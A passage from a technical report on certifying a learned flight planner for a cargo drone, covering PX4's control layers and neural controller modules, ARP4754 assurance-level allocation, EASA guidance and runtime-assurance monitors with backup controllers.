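Suppliers of both kinds of product may call them "certifiable", which means only that the supplier believes its evidence would satisfy an authority. An authority normally approves an aircraft or a piece of equipment with a particular version of the software installed, not the software by itself. Even a complete set of DO-178C documents from the supplier is therefore only part of what the cargo aircraft's maker needs. The maker still has to show that the software suits the aircraft's motors, sensors and failure conditions,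 and that its own settings haven't invalidated the supplier's tests.

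## At which layer can a learned controller enter PX4, and what remains beneath it?

PX4 accepts outside commands at every layer of its control cascade, from the target position down to the power of each motor. A learned planner for the cargo aircraft would normally enter at the top and keep all the conventional loops beneath it. PX4 also includes two experimental neural controllers that command the motors directly, with no conventional loop beneath them.

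### From positions to motor commands

An application on a companion computer can choose which control layer it commands in Offboard mode. PX4's *Offboard Mode (Generic/All Frames)* describes seven kinds of command, and PX4 runs only the control loops below the level of the command in use. The table gives examples for the cargo aircraft, assuming its maker has limited speed to 12 m/s and tilt to 35 degrees.

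| Network's output | Conventional code beneath it | Dangerous command PX4 would limit | Dangerous command PX4 would carry out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | Position, velocity, attitude and body-rate loops, mixer | A sudden jump of 200 m, which it would fly at 12 m/s | A position inside a building |
| Velocity | Velocity, attitude and body-rate loops, mixer | 50 m/s | 10 m/s towards a crane |
| Acceleration | Tilt and thrust limits, attitude and body-rate loops, mixer | An acceleration that needs a 70-degree tilt | 1 m/s² for 20 seconds, which adds up to 20 m/s |
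| Attitude and thrust | Attitude and body-rate loops, mixer | An instant change of attitude, which it would slow down | An 80-degree tilt |
| Body rates and thrust | Body-rate loop, mixer | Almost none | A roll of 30 degrees per second that never stops |
| Thrust and torque | Mixer | More torque than the motors can produce | A steady torque that flips the aircraft |
| Motor commands | Output driver | More than full power | All motors on one side stopped |

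The biggest change comes between acceleration and attitude commands. With position, velocity and acceleration commands, PX4 calculates the tilt and limits it, so a bad network output can send the aircraft to the wrong place but should not tip it over. From attitude commands downwards, the network controls how far the aircraft tilts.

Suppose the motors can lift twice the aircraft's weight. At a tilt of θ, the upward part of full thrust is 2·cos θ times the weight, so the aircraft can hold its height only up to a tilt of 60 degrees. At 80 degrees, full thrust supports only 35% of the weight. An aircraft 60 metres above the town would reach the ground in a little over four seconds, even with the attitude and body-rate loops working as designed.

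Most neural controllers for quadrotors output body rates and total thrust, as Eschmann, Albani and Loianno point out in *RAPTOR* (2025). The body-rate loop corrects for gusts and uneven motors many times a second, so the network doesn't have to. The loop adds little protection against the network's own mistakes, because even a loop that works well will follow a command that rolls the aircraft upside down.

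The safest entry point is slightly above the layers in the table. PX4's newer interface for companion computers has a "go-to" command, which takes a position and passes it through a smoothing step with limits on speed and acceleration. An application can lower the speed limits but cannot raise them. The planner still has to choose a safe destination and a safe route to it.

### Late, invalid and conflicting commands

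A planner can also fail by sending nothing or by sending a value that isn't a usable number. PX4's Offboard mode requires a signal at least twice a second to show that the planner is still running. If the signal stops for longer than a set time, PX4 leaves the mode and lands or takes another failsafe action.

With MAVLink, the setpoints themselves serve as the sign of life, but a ROS 2 application sends a separate message for this purpose, and PX4 does not start a failsafe just because the setpoints have stopped. If the planner freezes while another part of its program keeps sending the sign of life, PX4 continues with the last setpoint. An aircraft told to fly to a position in open air would wait there, but it would keep moving if the last setpoint was a velocity. Version 1.18 adds a configurable setpoint timeout to the newer interface, but not to Offboard mode.

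PX4's notes on version 1.18 also describe two errors that a single invalid message could trigger. An attitude setpoint with an unusable orientation switched off attitude control until someone restarted the flight controller. A NaN thrust value in a MAVLink attitude message stopped all the lift motors of a multirotor. PX4 now ignores both. Before these fixes, a planner that sent attitudes could disable the inner loop meant to protect the aircraft from the planner.

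The fixes do not make every invalid value safe. If a NaN (not a number) thrust value reaches the mixer by another route, version 1.18 stops the motors, which is sensible on a workbench but brings the aircraft down in flight.

ROS 2 also complicates separation, because PX4 cannot distinguish messages from the companion computer from its own internal ones. A faulty program could publish motor commands while PX4's loops are publishing theirs, and PX4's documentation warns that this may be catastrophic. PX4 relies on the application to publish setpoints only in Offboard mode and only of the kind it has declared. The cargo aircraft's maker would do better to remove the lower-level message types from the link between the two computers, so that a planner meant to send positions cannot send anything else.

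### mc_nn_control: one network in place of the whole cascade

The small flight controller in the earlier calculations, with 15 inputs, 3,236 parameters and four outputs, has the same layout as the network in PX4's mc_nn_control module. According to PX4's *Neural Networks*, its inputs are:

- the distance to the target position along three axes (3 numbers)
- the aircraft's orientation, as the first two rows of a rotation matrix (6 numbers)
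- its velocity (3 numbers)
- its rotation rates (3 numbers)

The third row of the matrix follows from the other two, so omitting it loses no information. The outputs are the forces the four motors should produce, and conventional code converts them into PX4's motor commands.

Hegre, Rehberg and colleagues (2025) describe training and testing such a network in *A Neural Network Mode for PX4 on Embedded Flight Controllers*. They weighed a quadrotor, estimated its inertia from a computer model and calculated its motors' thrust from their speed in a hover. They used these figures to build a simulated copy in Aerial Gym, a simulator that runs many flights in parallel. They then trained the network by reinforcement learning, with a reward based on position and orientation errors, speed, rotation, the size of the motor commands and how abruptly these changed.

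The real quadrotor weighed 1.2 kg. The researchers took off in PX4's normal position mode, switched to the network in mid-air, let it fly a square and switched back to land. The quadrotor followed the square about as well as in simulation. The motor commands varied more than expected, probably because the simulator had the wrong time constants for the motors.

The test shows that the method works on a real flight controller under favourable conditions. A motion-capture system in the laboratory measured the aircraft's position and orientation precisely and often. Outdoors, the network would have to work with GPS errors and a less accurate velocity estimate. PX4's own version of the module contains a network trained for a different aircraft, the X500 V2, so the published flight is not direct evidence that the weights a user would install work.

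The flight controller had enough computing power to run the network. The module runs whenever a new rotation rate arrives, which was 650 times a second, or every 1,538 microseconds. The network's calculation took about 93.4 microseconds and the whole loop about 137.6, or 9% of each cycle. The network performs the same 3,136 multiplications each time, so its running time should vary little. A certification case would still need a worst-case running time that includes interruptions from other tasks.

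The network replaces the position, velocity, attitude and body-rate loops as well as the mixer, so no inner loop runs beneath it. The speed and tilt limits that those loops applied are also gone. If the network outputs a command that flips the aircraft, the output driver will pass it to the motors.

One easily missed weakness is that the network has no memory, so it has nothing like the accumulated-error term in a conventional loop. If the aircraft carries more weight than it did in training, the network will produce extra lift only when the aircraft is below its target height, so the aircraft will probably hover too low. The conventional loops would remove this error because they accumulate it over time.

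The other concerns invalid inputs. Suppose one of the 15 inputs is not a number, and the programmer has written the ReLU rule as in the earlier code. Every neuron in the first layer uses that input, so none of their totals is a number either. The test "total > 0" is then false for all 64 neurons, and their outputs become zero. The network would still produce four ordinary-looking motor forces, but they would no longer depend on the aircraft's motion. A check for invalid motor commands would find nothing wrong, so the code has to check the inputs.

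The conversion code around the network matters as much as the network itself. The vertical axis points down in PX4's coordinates and up in the simulator's. If a programmer forgot to convert the position error, an aircraft one metre below its target would give the network the input for one that is a metre above, and the network would steer it further down. This code is short and conventional, so engineers can write requirements for it and verify it under DO-178C in the usual way.

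### RAPTOR: one network for many quadrotors

PX4's developers recommend training a new network for each type of aircraft that uses mc_nn_control. Eschmann and colleagues designed RAPTOR to avoid this. Its network adapts to an unfamiliar quadrotor while flying it, without any change to its weights. They trained it in three steps:

1. They generated 1,000 simulated quadrotors at random, with masses from 20 grams to 5 kg, maximum thrust from 1.5 to 5 times the weight, and different motor delays.
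2. They used reinforcement learning to train a separate "teacher" network for each one. The teachers had information that a real aircraft usually lacks, such as the exact motor speeds and the force of the wind. A single laptop trained all 1,000 in about 34 hours.
3. They trained one "student" network to imitate all the teachers. The student flew each simulated quadrotor without being told which one it was, and the training program adjusted its weights to bring its motor commands closer to those of the right teacher. This took about two hours.

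The researchers had first tried to train a single network with memory directly by reinforcement learning, but it showed no sign of converging.

The teachers' reward at each step was roughly

1.5 − distance from the target − 0.2 × heading error − change in motor commands,

with a penalty of 100 for leaving the permitted range of positions and speeds. A teacher that hovered steadily half a metre from its target, pointing the right way, would therefore earn 1.0 per step, and a loss of control would cost it as much as 100 such steps. Nothing in the formula says how far the aircraft may tilt near people.

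The student has only 2,084 parameters. Its memory consists of 16 numbers that carry over from one step to the next. The student also receives its previous motor commands, so it can adjust if doubling a command quadruples the thrust. To test whether the memory held such information, the researchers fitted a linear formula to the 16 numbers. The formula accounted for about 95% of the variation in thrust-to-weight ratio between quadrotors.

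Eschmann and colleagues flew the same network on ten real quadrotors, weighing from 32 grams to 2.4 kg, with four kinds of flight-control software, including PX4. In a figure-eight flown at 5.5 seconds per lap, the typical tracking error ranged from 17 to 29 cm. On one small quadrotor it was 19 cm, compared with 17 cm for a network trained specifically for that aircraft, so the ability to adapt reduced accuracy only slightly.

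The network also recovered after a blow from below tilted a quadrotor by more than 90 degrees, and it flew one with a mixture of two-bladed and three-bladed propellers, which was absent from its training. Outdoors, it flew at up to 10 m/s in gusts of up to 10 m/s. It could still hover with 1.2 kg of water bottles on board.

*RAPTOR*, the guide to the PX4 version, reports speeds above 17 m/s and no crashes in tests by the controller's developers, but gives no total flight time. The experiments are impressive evidence that the controller adapts, but they were not designed to measure a failure rate.

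They did reveal a dependence on the state estimator. Some of the quadrotors bobbed slowly up and down, and the researchers reproduced this in simulation by delaying the velocity measurement by 10 to 30 milliseconds. The network infers how the aircraft responds largely from changes in velocity, so a late measurement distorts that inference. The researchers reduced the problem by adding accelerometer data to the velocity signal, and they suggest training with noisier velocities.

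The network's ability to adapt is also limited. In a simulator, it kept control of a quadrotor whose maximum thrust was 12 times its weight, more than double the highest ratio in training, but made large height errors. The cargo aircraft is a hundred times heavier than the heaviest quadrotor in training, and its large propellers would probably respond more slowly. Its maker would have to train a new network and could not reuse the flight results.

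RAPTOR is smaller than the network in mc_nn_control but harder to verify. It has memory, so the same sensor readings can lead to different motor commands depending on what happened in the preceding seconds. A proof about one step would have to cover 22 inputs and 16 stored numbers. The memory cells also use smooth activation functions instead of piecewise-linear ReLU, so a solver cannot split the problem into linear cases.

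| | mc_nn_control | RAPTOR |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs and outputs | 15 inputs, 4 motor commands | 22 inputs, 4 motor commands |
| Parameters | 3,236 | 2,084 |
| Memory between steps | None | 16 numbers |
| Aircraft in training | One | 1,000 simulated quadrotors |
| Where the weights are | In the firmware | On the SD card |
| Conventional loops beneath | None | None |

Keeping the weights on the SD card speeds up research, because users can upload a new network without reinstalling PX4. For certification, however, it means the firmware version no longer identifies the software that flies the aircraft. PX4 1.18 comes with a list of everything that went into the firmware, but that list would not include a file added to the card later. The maker would have to control the weights as strictly as the code and prevent the flight controller from starting with the wrong file.

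### Status in version 1.18

PX4 introduced mc_nn_control in version 1.17 and announced it as a path for research and bench testing, "not a replacement for the production controller". RAPTOR followed in version 1.18, which PX4 lists as the current stable release. The documentation labels both modules as experimental, for use at the user's own risk. The release notes for 1.18 mention neither module.

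Users have to build special firmware to get a neural controller. On many boards, the mc_nn_control module fits only if they leave out other modules, such as those for fixed-wing aircraft. The normal version of PX4 therefore does not include a neural controller in its list of flight modes.

### How a network takes control

Both modules appear to the pilot as additional flight modes. They use an interface that PX4 designed for modes running on a companion computer, although they run on the flight controller itself. For mc_nn_control, PX4's *Neural Network Module* describes the process:

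1. When PX4 starts, the module asks the commander, which manages flight modes and failsafes, to register a new mode and a pre-flight check.
2. The commander replies with an identification number for each.
3. The module specifies which conventional modules should run while its mode is active. It turns off control allocation, because otherwise the mixer and the network would both send motor commands.
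4. The commander regularly asks whether the mode is ready, and the module has to answer. In its answer it can list what it needs, such as a valid position estimate.
5. When the pilot selects the mode, the module sees its own number in the commander's status message and starts sending motor commands.

The list in step 4 matters for safety because PX4 will not apply a requirement that the programmer leaves out. If the module lists a position estimate as a requirement, PX4 will refuse to activate the mode without one and will start a failsafe if the estimate is lost in flight. The commander also starts a failsafe when the mode stops responding, but this check does not catch a network that responds on time while flipping the aircraft.

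A mode can optionally ask the commander to defer failsafes that PX4 considers non-essential, though this does not by itself keep the network in control. PX4's example is an aircraft that ignores a low battery until it finishes lowering a load on a winch. The mc_nn_control module does not use this option. For the cargo aircraft, the maker should probably disable it for any learned component, because a planner that can postpone a landing partly controls the protection against its own mistakes.

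A mode on a companion computer can replace one of PX4's built-in modes, such as Return. Any failsafe that selects Return would then activate the replacement, and PX4 would use its original version only if the replacement crashed or stopped responding. If the replacement contained a neural network, a failsafe meant to take control away from one learned component could hand it to another.

### Switching back to the conventional loops

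The conventional controllers remain in the firmware while a network is flying. A pilot can return to them at any time by selecting another mode on the radio transmitter or at the ground station. For first tests, RAPTOR's developers recommend a spring-loaded switch, so that the network flies only while the pilot holds the switch. They suggest holding it for only a fraction of a second at first.

In Offboard mode, the pilot can also take over by moving the sticks quickly. Since version 1.18, moving a stick through half its travel in about half a second triggers this override at the default setting, while holding a stick in one position does not. PX4 documents the override for automatic modes and Offboard mode, so someone testing a neural mode should rely on the switch.

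A failsafe can make the change without a pilot. Depending on the settings, it may respond to a lost radio link, a low battery, a missing estimate or a mode that has stopped responding. Version 1.18 adds a check that ends the flight, and can release a parachute, if a multirotor falls too far below its height setpoint in altitude-controlled flight. That check reacts to what the aircraft is doing, but only after it has lost height. None of these failsafes checks whether the network's motor commands are sensible before they reach the motors.

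The pilot has very little time to switch back to the conventional loops. If a network starts rolling the aircraft at 60 degrees per second and the pilot takes one second to notice and press the switch, the conventional loops take over with the aircraft tilted 60 degrees and still rotating. A small quadrotor with powerful motors may recover from that, but a 500 kg aircraft near rooftops may not. A remote pilot watching delayed video would react even later. An automatic monitor could switch much sooner, but PX4's neural modules don't include one.

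Switching back to the conventional loops also helps only if the network caused the problem. Those loops use the same state estimator and memory as the network, so a wrong attitude estimate or an overwritten gain would persist after the switch.

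## Can ARP4754 give a learned planner a lower level than the loop beneath it?

ARP4754 lets designers give an item a lower level than its function if something independent would also have to fail before anyone got hurt. The cargo aircraft's conventional inner loop does not provide this protection, because it would follow the planner's path even into a building. A planner with only that loop beneath it therefore needs level A. An independent monitor with a backup controller could lower the planner to level C, which is still one level above what a network can meet under existing standards.

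### Errors that have to coincide

Designers begin with a failure condition and look for every minimal combination of errors that would cause it. A combination is minimal if removing any one error would prevent the condition. ARP4754 calls each of these combinations a functional failure set.

Suppose the cargo aircraft runs out of power over the town because the battery gauge reads too high and a separate low-voltage alarm fails to sound. Neither error alone would cause this, so together they form a two-member set. If a faulty power controller could cut off the motors by itself, that error would form a one-member set.

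Sorokos, Papadopoulos and colleagues, in *Automating Allocation of Development Assurance Levels*, explain how levels follow from these sets in revision A of the standard. A set with one member gives that member the full level of the failure condition. For larger sets, designers can choose between two options:

| Failure condition | One member keeps the full level | Two members share the burden |
|---|---|---|
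| Catastrophic | One at A, all others at C or higher | Two at B, all others at C or higher |
| Hazardous | One at B, all others at D or higher | Two at C, all others at D or higher |

No member can drop more than two levels, however many independent members the set has, so no member of a catastrophic set can drop to level D.

These rules are stricter than simple multiplication would suggest. The failure limit for level C is 10⁻⁵ per flight hour. If two independent items really failed at that rate, both would fail in the same hour about once in 10¹⁰ hours, which is well within the catastrophic limit. ARP4754 still does not permit a pair of level C items where failure would be catastrophic. The caution makes sense because a level is not a failure rate. In a reply to comments on a 2016 rule proposal, EASA explained that for development errors, a target such as "extremely improbable" translates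 into a level of confidence in the development process. Confidence in two items cannot be multiplied like failure rates if both could contain the same mistake.

Which option is cheaper depends on the items. In an invented example, Sorokos and colleagues set the cost of developing an item at 50 for level A, 40 for B and 20 for C. Developing one item to A and the other to C costs 70, while developing both to B costs 80. For a learned planner, cost hardly matters, because there is no accepted way yet to bring a network to level B.

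An item that belongs to several sets must satisfy the rules for all of them. The battery gauge could have level C if the alarm had level A, unless the gauge could also cause a crash by itself in some other way.

The details may have changed since revision A, which dates from 2010. *ARP4754A 🡢 ARP4754B*, a comparison by AFuzion, which sells training in the standard, lists changes to level assignment among the updates in revision B. SAE International's *ARP4754B Clarification Notice* (2026) recommends ways to put revision B into practice but sets no regulatory requirements. The maker of the cargo aircraft would need to settle its allocation of levels under revision B.

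### What counts as independent

Both options assume that no single mistake can affect every member of a set. ARP4754 distinguishes two kinds of independence because such a mistake can arise in different ways.

Functional independence guards against mistakes in shared requirements. Suppose the planner and its monitor share a requirement written on the assumption that no building on the route is taller than 60 metres. Neither would protect the aircraft from a new 80-metre tower, even if two teams had written the software independently.

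Item independence guards against mistakes in shared development work. If both teams use the same faulty library to convert map coordinates, the planner and the monitor may both place the tower 50 metres from its true position, even if their requirements are separate.

Engineers look for these weaknesses through common-mode analysis. For each combination of errors they have treated as independent, they search for one mistake or event that could cause all of them. If they find one, it forms a new failure set with a single member. Sorokos and colleagues' program treats a shared power supply or data source this way, so the levels it allocates already account for the shared cause.

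In the cargo aircraft, the planner and the monitor could easily share an obstacle map. If a crane is missing from that map, both would accept a path through the crane, and the omission alone would cause a collision. The map would then need level A evidence, or the monitor would need another way to detect cranes. The same applies to a shared position estimate.

The monitor also would not be independent if it ran as another module on a typical PX4 flight controller, because an error in the logger could overwrite the monitor's memory.

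### Three designs for the cargo aircraft

The failure condition in this example is the aircraft flying into an occupied building. The levels in the table are based on the assumptions that this is catastrophic and that catastrophic means level A, as it does for an airliner. The regulator might set a lower level for a drone, and the planner's level could then drop too.

| Design | What has to err | Lowest level for a learned planner |
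|---|---|---|
| Planner above the conventional loops | The planner | A |
| Planner with an independent monitor and backup controller | The planner, and either the monitor or the backup | C, if the monitor and backup have A |
| Two dissimilar learned planners that check each other | Both planners | B for both, or A for one and C for the other |

Suppose a learned planner above the conventional loops outputs a position behind an office block, and the straight line there passes through the sixth floor. The aircraft follows that line and hits the building at 12 m/s, even though every conventional loop meets its requirements. The planner's error is enough to cause the crash, so the failure set has one member and the planner needs level A.

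A better inner loop would only make the aircraft follow the bad path more accurately. The loop also needs level A, because an error in it could tip the aircraft over regardless of the path the planner chose.

The conventional loops protect against some of the planner's mistakes. If the planner asks for 50 m/s, the aircraft exceeds its speed limit only if the code that enforces the limit also fails. For that failure condition, the planner could have level C and the limiting code level A. But a planner error alone can fly the aircraft into a building, so the planner is the only member of the failure set for that condition, and the higher level applies to it.

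**Planner with a monitor and backup controller.** The monitor checks the planner's output, and the backup controller takes over if the monitor rejects it. Several combinations of errors could still lead to a collision:

| Errors that lead to the collision | Levels that satisfy the rules |
|---|---|
| The planner picks a bad path and the monitor accepts it | Planner C, monitor A |
| The planner picks a bad path, and the backup controller takes over but does not avoid the building | Planner C, backup A |
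| The switch between planner and backup passes on a corrupted setpoint | Switch A |
| The state estimator places the aircraft 20 metres from its true position | State estimator A |

The planner is the only part in this table that gets a reduction. The maker could instead give both the planner and the monitor level B, but the network can't reach that level.

Level C is also justified only if a planner error is not very dangerous when the monitor and backup work properly. If the backup controller brings the aircraft to a hover and then flies it to a clear landing site, the error does little more than delay the delivery. If the backup can only land straight away, it may come down on a busy street. The planner's error could then kill someone without any other part failing, and the planner would need level A again.

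*Run Time Assurance as an Alternate Concept to Contemporary Development Assurance Processes* (Peterson, DeVore and colleagues, 2020) applies this kind of allocation to an imaginary air taxi based on a reference design from Uber Elevate, Uber's air-taxi project. Highly automated landing software had a low assurance level, while the monitor and a simpler, more manual control mode had a high one. NASA and the FAA paid for the study, but it does not set policy for either. Peterson and colleagues concluded that the architecture makes complex systems easier to certify and that the most important part is defining the boundary at which the monitor steps in.

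The simpler control mode of the study's air taxi relied on a highly trained pilot on board, who could look out of the window and choose somewhere to land. The cargo aircraft's backup controller would have to do this itself, or a remote pilot would have to do it over a radio link. The cargo aircraft would therefore need more level A software than in the study.

If two planners check each other, a bad path gets through only if both make compatible mistakes. But for a catastrophic condition, the rules require either two planners at level B or one at A and the other at C. Two learned planners at level C are not enough, even if they are perfectly independent. The code that compares them would probably also need level A, since it sits between the planners and the control loops and could corrupt a good setpoint.

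The maker could develop a conventional planner at level A and use it to check a learned one at level C. But if the conventional planner could choose good paths through a town alone, there would be less reason to add a learned one. The conventional software would more likely be a monitor, which has the easier task of judging whether a proposed path is safe.

Planners' outputs are also hard to compare. If one planner goes left around a tower and the other goes right, both can be correct, but averaging their paths would send the aircraft into the tower. The comparison would have to check whether each path is safe by the other planner's criteria, and the aircraft would still need a safe fallback when one is not.

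### Two networks read a runway sign

The clearest attempt to reach a higher level by combining two networks is the level C version of the runway-sign system. *Towards Design Assurance Level C for Machine-Learning Airborne Applications* (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2022) proposed combining architectural protection with checks designed for machine learning. Dmitriev and colleagues built the system a year later. It uses a monitor to compare two level D networks, which matches the sharing option, where both members are one level below the function.

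The researchers tried hard to keep the networks independent:

| | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Type | YOLOv2, which finds and classifies signs in one pass | Faster R-CNN, which first proposes regions and then classifies them |
| Main part of the network | 19 layers | 50 layers |
| Software | MATLAB | Python |
| Source of training images | FlightGear simulator | X-Plane simulator |

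Different people developed the two networks, and the requirements also called for different hardware and separate verification teams. The researchers regard shared training data as a significant cause of common errors, so they stored the two datasets in separate repositories to prevent images from getting mixed between them.

The monitor passes on the first network's answer only if both networks identify the same sign and place it in roughly the same part of the image. The area where their bounding boxes overlap, divided by the total area the boxes cover, must be at least 0.32. Two boxes of equal size reach that value when they share about half their area, so the test is fairly lenient.

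Dmitriev and colleagues chose a threshold of 0.32 to keep the system available more than 95% of the time. That may be acceptable for a taxiing aircraft, which can stop if the system gives no output. In flight, a planner that chose a path once a second and failed 5% of the time would produce no path about three times a minute. A stricter threshold would catch more errors but make these gaps more frequent.

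The threshold depends on how often the two networks agree. The study reports this rate but not how often both networks are wrong, which a safety case depends on.

The datasets come from separate sources, but both had to meet the same requirements, which specified three American airports, four kinds of weather and distances of 10 to 16 metres from the sign. Both also consist mainly of simulated images. If the requirements omit something, such as a sign half covered by snow, neither network is likely to have learned to handle it. The researchers achieved a good deal of item independence but weaker functional independence.

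The rules for catastrophic conditions prevent the maker of the cargo aircraft from using the same method beneath a monitor to replace one level C planner with two level D networks. A collision would then require errors in both networks and the monitor, so all three would belong to the same failure set, and no member of that set can go below C. Over a reservoir, where losing the aircraft might be only hazardous, a single planner could have level D under a level B monitor. Restricting the route could therefore do more to lower the planner's level than adding another network.

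### Would two networks make the same mistake?

Two very different networks can still fail together if the same situations are difficult for both. Suppose 1% of flights take place in fog, and each planner misses an obstacle in half of its foggy images and in one in 200 of its clear ones. Each planner's average error rate is then about 1%. If their errors were independent overall, both would miss the obstacle in about 0.01% of images.

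Even if the errors are independent within each kind of weather, the real figure is much higher:

P(both wrong) = 0.01 × 0.5² + 0.99 × 0.005² ≈ 0.0025

That is 0.25%, or about 25 times as often as the simple calculation predicts. In general, for two networks with the same error rate in each situation,

P(both wrong) = p² + v,

where p is the average error rate and v is the variance of the error rate between situations. The familiar p² is correct only if every situation is equally difficult. Training the networks on different data helps if it makes different situations difficult for each of them. It does less to help with fog, which hides the obstacle from both cameras.

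A small test would probably miss the problem. Even with a joint error rate of 0.25%, a test of 150 images, the size of the test set for the first runway-sign network, would have roughly a two in three chance of showing no joint errors. The developers might conclude that the networks fail independently when in fact they had tested too few foggy images.

Comparing two networks' outputs catches fewer errors in a planner than in a sign reader. Two networks that both misread a sign may output different wrong signs, which the monitor can detect, but two planners that both fail to detect a crane will treat the space as empty, so their outputs match.

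Engineers would need far less testing if they could assume that the two planners err independently. To claim with 95% confidence that each planner makes a dangerous choice less than once in 10,000 choices, they would need each to make about 30,000 independent test choices without an error. Multiplying the two rates would then give one joint error in 100 million choices. Demonstrating that rate directly would take about 300 million test choices. Almost all of this reduction in testing depends on independence, which the smaller tests cannot confirm.

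A monitor that works differently from the planner avoids some of this difficulty. If it uses radar to measure the distance to obstacles and applies simple geometry, a gap in the planner's training images cannot affect it. Both could still fail because of a bad position estimate, but engineers can find that dependence by tracing the inputs. They would have a much harder time finding every situation that two trained networks both handle badly.

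### Does EASA allow the reduction?

According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA does not allow a machine-learning component a lower design-assurance level simply because it is part of a larger system. If that meant the network must always have the level of the whole system, a monitor could not lower that level, and the cargo aircraft's planner would stay at level A.

Issue 2 of EASA's concept paper uses narrower wording: "no assurance level reduction should be performed for items within AI/ML constituents". Here, the machine-learning constituent would be the whole planner. EASA tells applicants to use ARP4754B, with adaptation, to allocate levels down to the constituent. Constituents of the same system can have different levels.

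On this reading, the maker can use the monitor to argue that the whole planner needs only level C, but cannot then divide the planner into parts and give some of them level D. This is also compatible with Bezzecchi and colleagues' statement that the network must meet its assigned level in full. Making the planner part of a larger system with a conventional inner loop does not justify a lower level, because that loop, unlike an independent monitor, does not stop the planner's errors.

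*Safety Process for AI-based Application* (Dalla Corte, 2026), a thesis written with Leonardo's helicopter division, takes a similar approach to the overall process. Development follows the usual standards down to the individual items, and the machine-learning parts follow the W-shaped process only at that level. This fits the narrower reading, because engineers would settle the architecture before learning assurance begins.

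EASA's acceptance of the runway-sign design could depend on where the boundary of the constituent is drawn. If each network is its own constituent, ARP4754B allows level D for both. If they form a single constituent, lowering their levels would be the kind of internal reduction that EASA excludes. An applicant would want to agree on that boundary before training either network.

EASA recommends a monitor with a traditional backup system where developers cannot fully meet the objectives for learning assurance and explainability. The more critical the network's function, the more likely it is to need this protection. But EASA says the protection cannot make up for gaps in the safety assessment, and EASA may require it to be independent of the network.

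The maker might therefore want to use one monitor both to lower the planner from level A to level C and to excuse the level C objectives that the planner misses. A regulator could reasonably object, because the reduction assumes level C confidence in the planner, and the argument becomes circular if part of that confidence comes from the monitor.

EASA describes its limits as temporary and intends to revisit them as it gains experience. The narrower reading seems better, but the maker would still need to confirm it with EASA for this aircraft.

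### Would a level C planner fit the coming standard?

The first issue of the joint machine-learning standard, ED-324/ARP6983, is still a draft and covers IDAL C and D. It would cover the planner if the planner had level C and its monitor level A, but not if both had level B. The maker would first justify level C through the aircraft's architecture, then develop the planner to that level under the new standard.

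Without new guidance, the maker would have a permitted level for the planner but no standard way to meet it. At level C, DO-178C requires traceability and coverage that a single network cannot provide, and the minimum level for catastrophic conditions prevents the maker from assigning the planner level D instead.

EASA's current guidance also accepts level C, but it still excludes AI level 3. The planner might stay at AI level 2 if a remote pilot watches one aircraft, but one of EASA's examples of level 3A is an operator who supervises a fleet of drones and ends a flight after an alert. Supervising a fleet is cheaper for a delivery service than assigning a pilot to each aircraft, but it makes the planner harder to certify, even with a monitor.

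The maker would also have to produce the level A evidence for everything that justifies the planner's lower level. That includes the monitor, the backup controller and the switch, as well as PX4's state estimator and inner loop, which both the planner and the backup use.

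## How can a verified monitor take over from a learned component?

A monitor has to check whether the backup controller could still prevent a collision, and switch to that controller while it still can. It does not have to judge whether the planner's path is a good one. For a building ahead of the cargo aircraft, conventional code can do the check with a distance, a speed and a short formula. Getting trustworthy numbers for the formula is harder, and so is finding a backup action that is safe over a town.

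### The Simplex architecture

*ASTM F3269* (Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues) traces runtime assurance back to the Simplex architecture, which Seto and colleagues proposed in 1998. In Simplex, a high-performance controller that nobody can fully verify runs the system, and a simpler verified controller stands by to replace it. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) still proposes Simplex for systems built on much larger networks.

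On the cargo aircraft, it would work like this:

1. The learned planner sends a setpoint.
2. The monitor reads the aircraft's position and speed and the distance to any obstacle.
3. It works out whether the backup controller could still avoid a collision if it took over only at the next check.
4. If so, the switch passes the planner's setpoint to the control loops.
5. If not, the switch passes on the backup controller's setpoint at once, which tells the aircraft to brake and hover.
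6. When the danger is over and the planner's output is acceptable again, the monitor can return control to the planner.

PX4's Hold mode could serve as the backup controller if someone produced the evidence for it. For a network that commands the motors directly, the backup would be the conventional loops it replaced.

Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) point out in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* that such a monitor works the same way whatever is inside the controller it supervises. Verifying the monitor is no harder if the network has three million parameters instead of three thousand, and the maker does not have to verify it again after retraining the network. The monitor saves less work under ARP4754, which still requires level C evidence for the planner itself if a collision would be catastrophic.

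### The safe set and the recoverable set

The monitor's decision depends on the aircraft's state, which in this example is its distance from the building and its speed towards it. The safe set contains every state in which the aircraft is not currently breaking a safety rule. An aircraft one metre from the building and flying towards it at 15 m/s is still in the safe set, although it will hit the building in less than a tenth of a second.

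The recoverable set is smaller than the safe set because it contains only the states from which the backup controller can keep the aircraft in the safe set from then on. (Hobbs and colleagues call the safe set the constraint set, and the recoverable set the safe set.) The size of the recoverable set depends on the backup controller. One that can climb over the building as well as brake can rescue the aircraft from more states.

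The monitor must switch to the backup controller before the aircraft leaves the recoverable set, because after that the backup cannot prevent a collision. Since the monitor checks only at intervals, it has to switch as soon as the aircraft could leave the set before the next check takes effect.

The backup action also has to end in something the aircraft can keep doing. A multirotor can hover, but only until its battery runs low, so the backup controller needs a landing site within reach. An aeroplane needs a different action, such as a level turn, because it cannot stop in the air.

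Engineers can sometimes describe the recoverable set with a formula. If the motion is too complicated for that, the monitor can simulate the backup controller from the current state. If the simulated flight breaks no rule and ends in a stable hover, the state is recoverable. The simulation then becomes part of the monitor and must finish before the next check is due.

### How far from the building must the monitor act?

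Suppose the maker has raised the cargo aircraft's speed limit from 12 to 15 m/s, and the aircraft is flying towards an office block at that speed. It needs 0.3 seconds to begin braking, which covers the distance measurement, the wait for the next check, the switch and the time to tilt backwards. It then slows down at 4 m/s², which takes a tilt of about 22 degrees. With speed v, delay t and braking a,

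stopping distance = v × t + v² / 2a = 15 × 0.3 + 15² / (2 × 4) = 4.5 + 28.1 = 32.6 m.

The monitor therefore has to switch when the building is still at least 32.6 metres away. The same formula shows which assumptions matter most:

| Change | Stopping distance |
|---|---|
| None | 32.6 m |
| Delay of 0.6 s instead of 0.3 s | 37.1 m |
| Speed of 7.5 m/s instead of 15 m/s | 9.3 m |
| Braking of 2 m/s² instead of 4 m/s² | 60.8 m |

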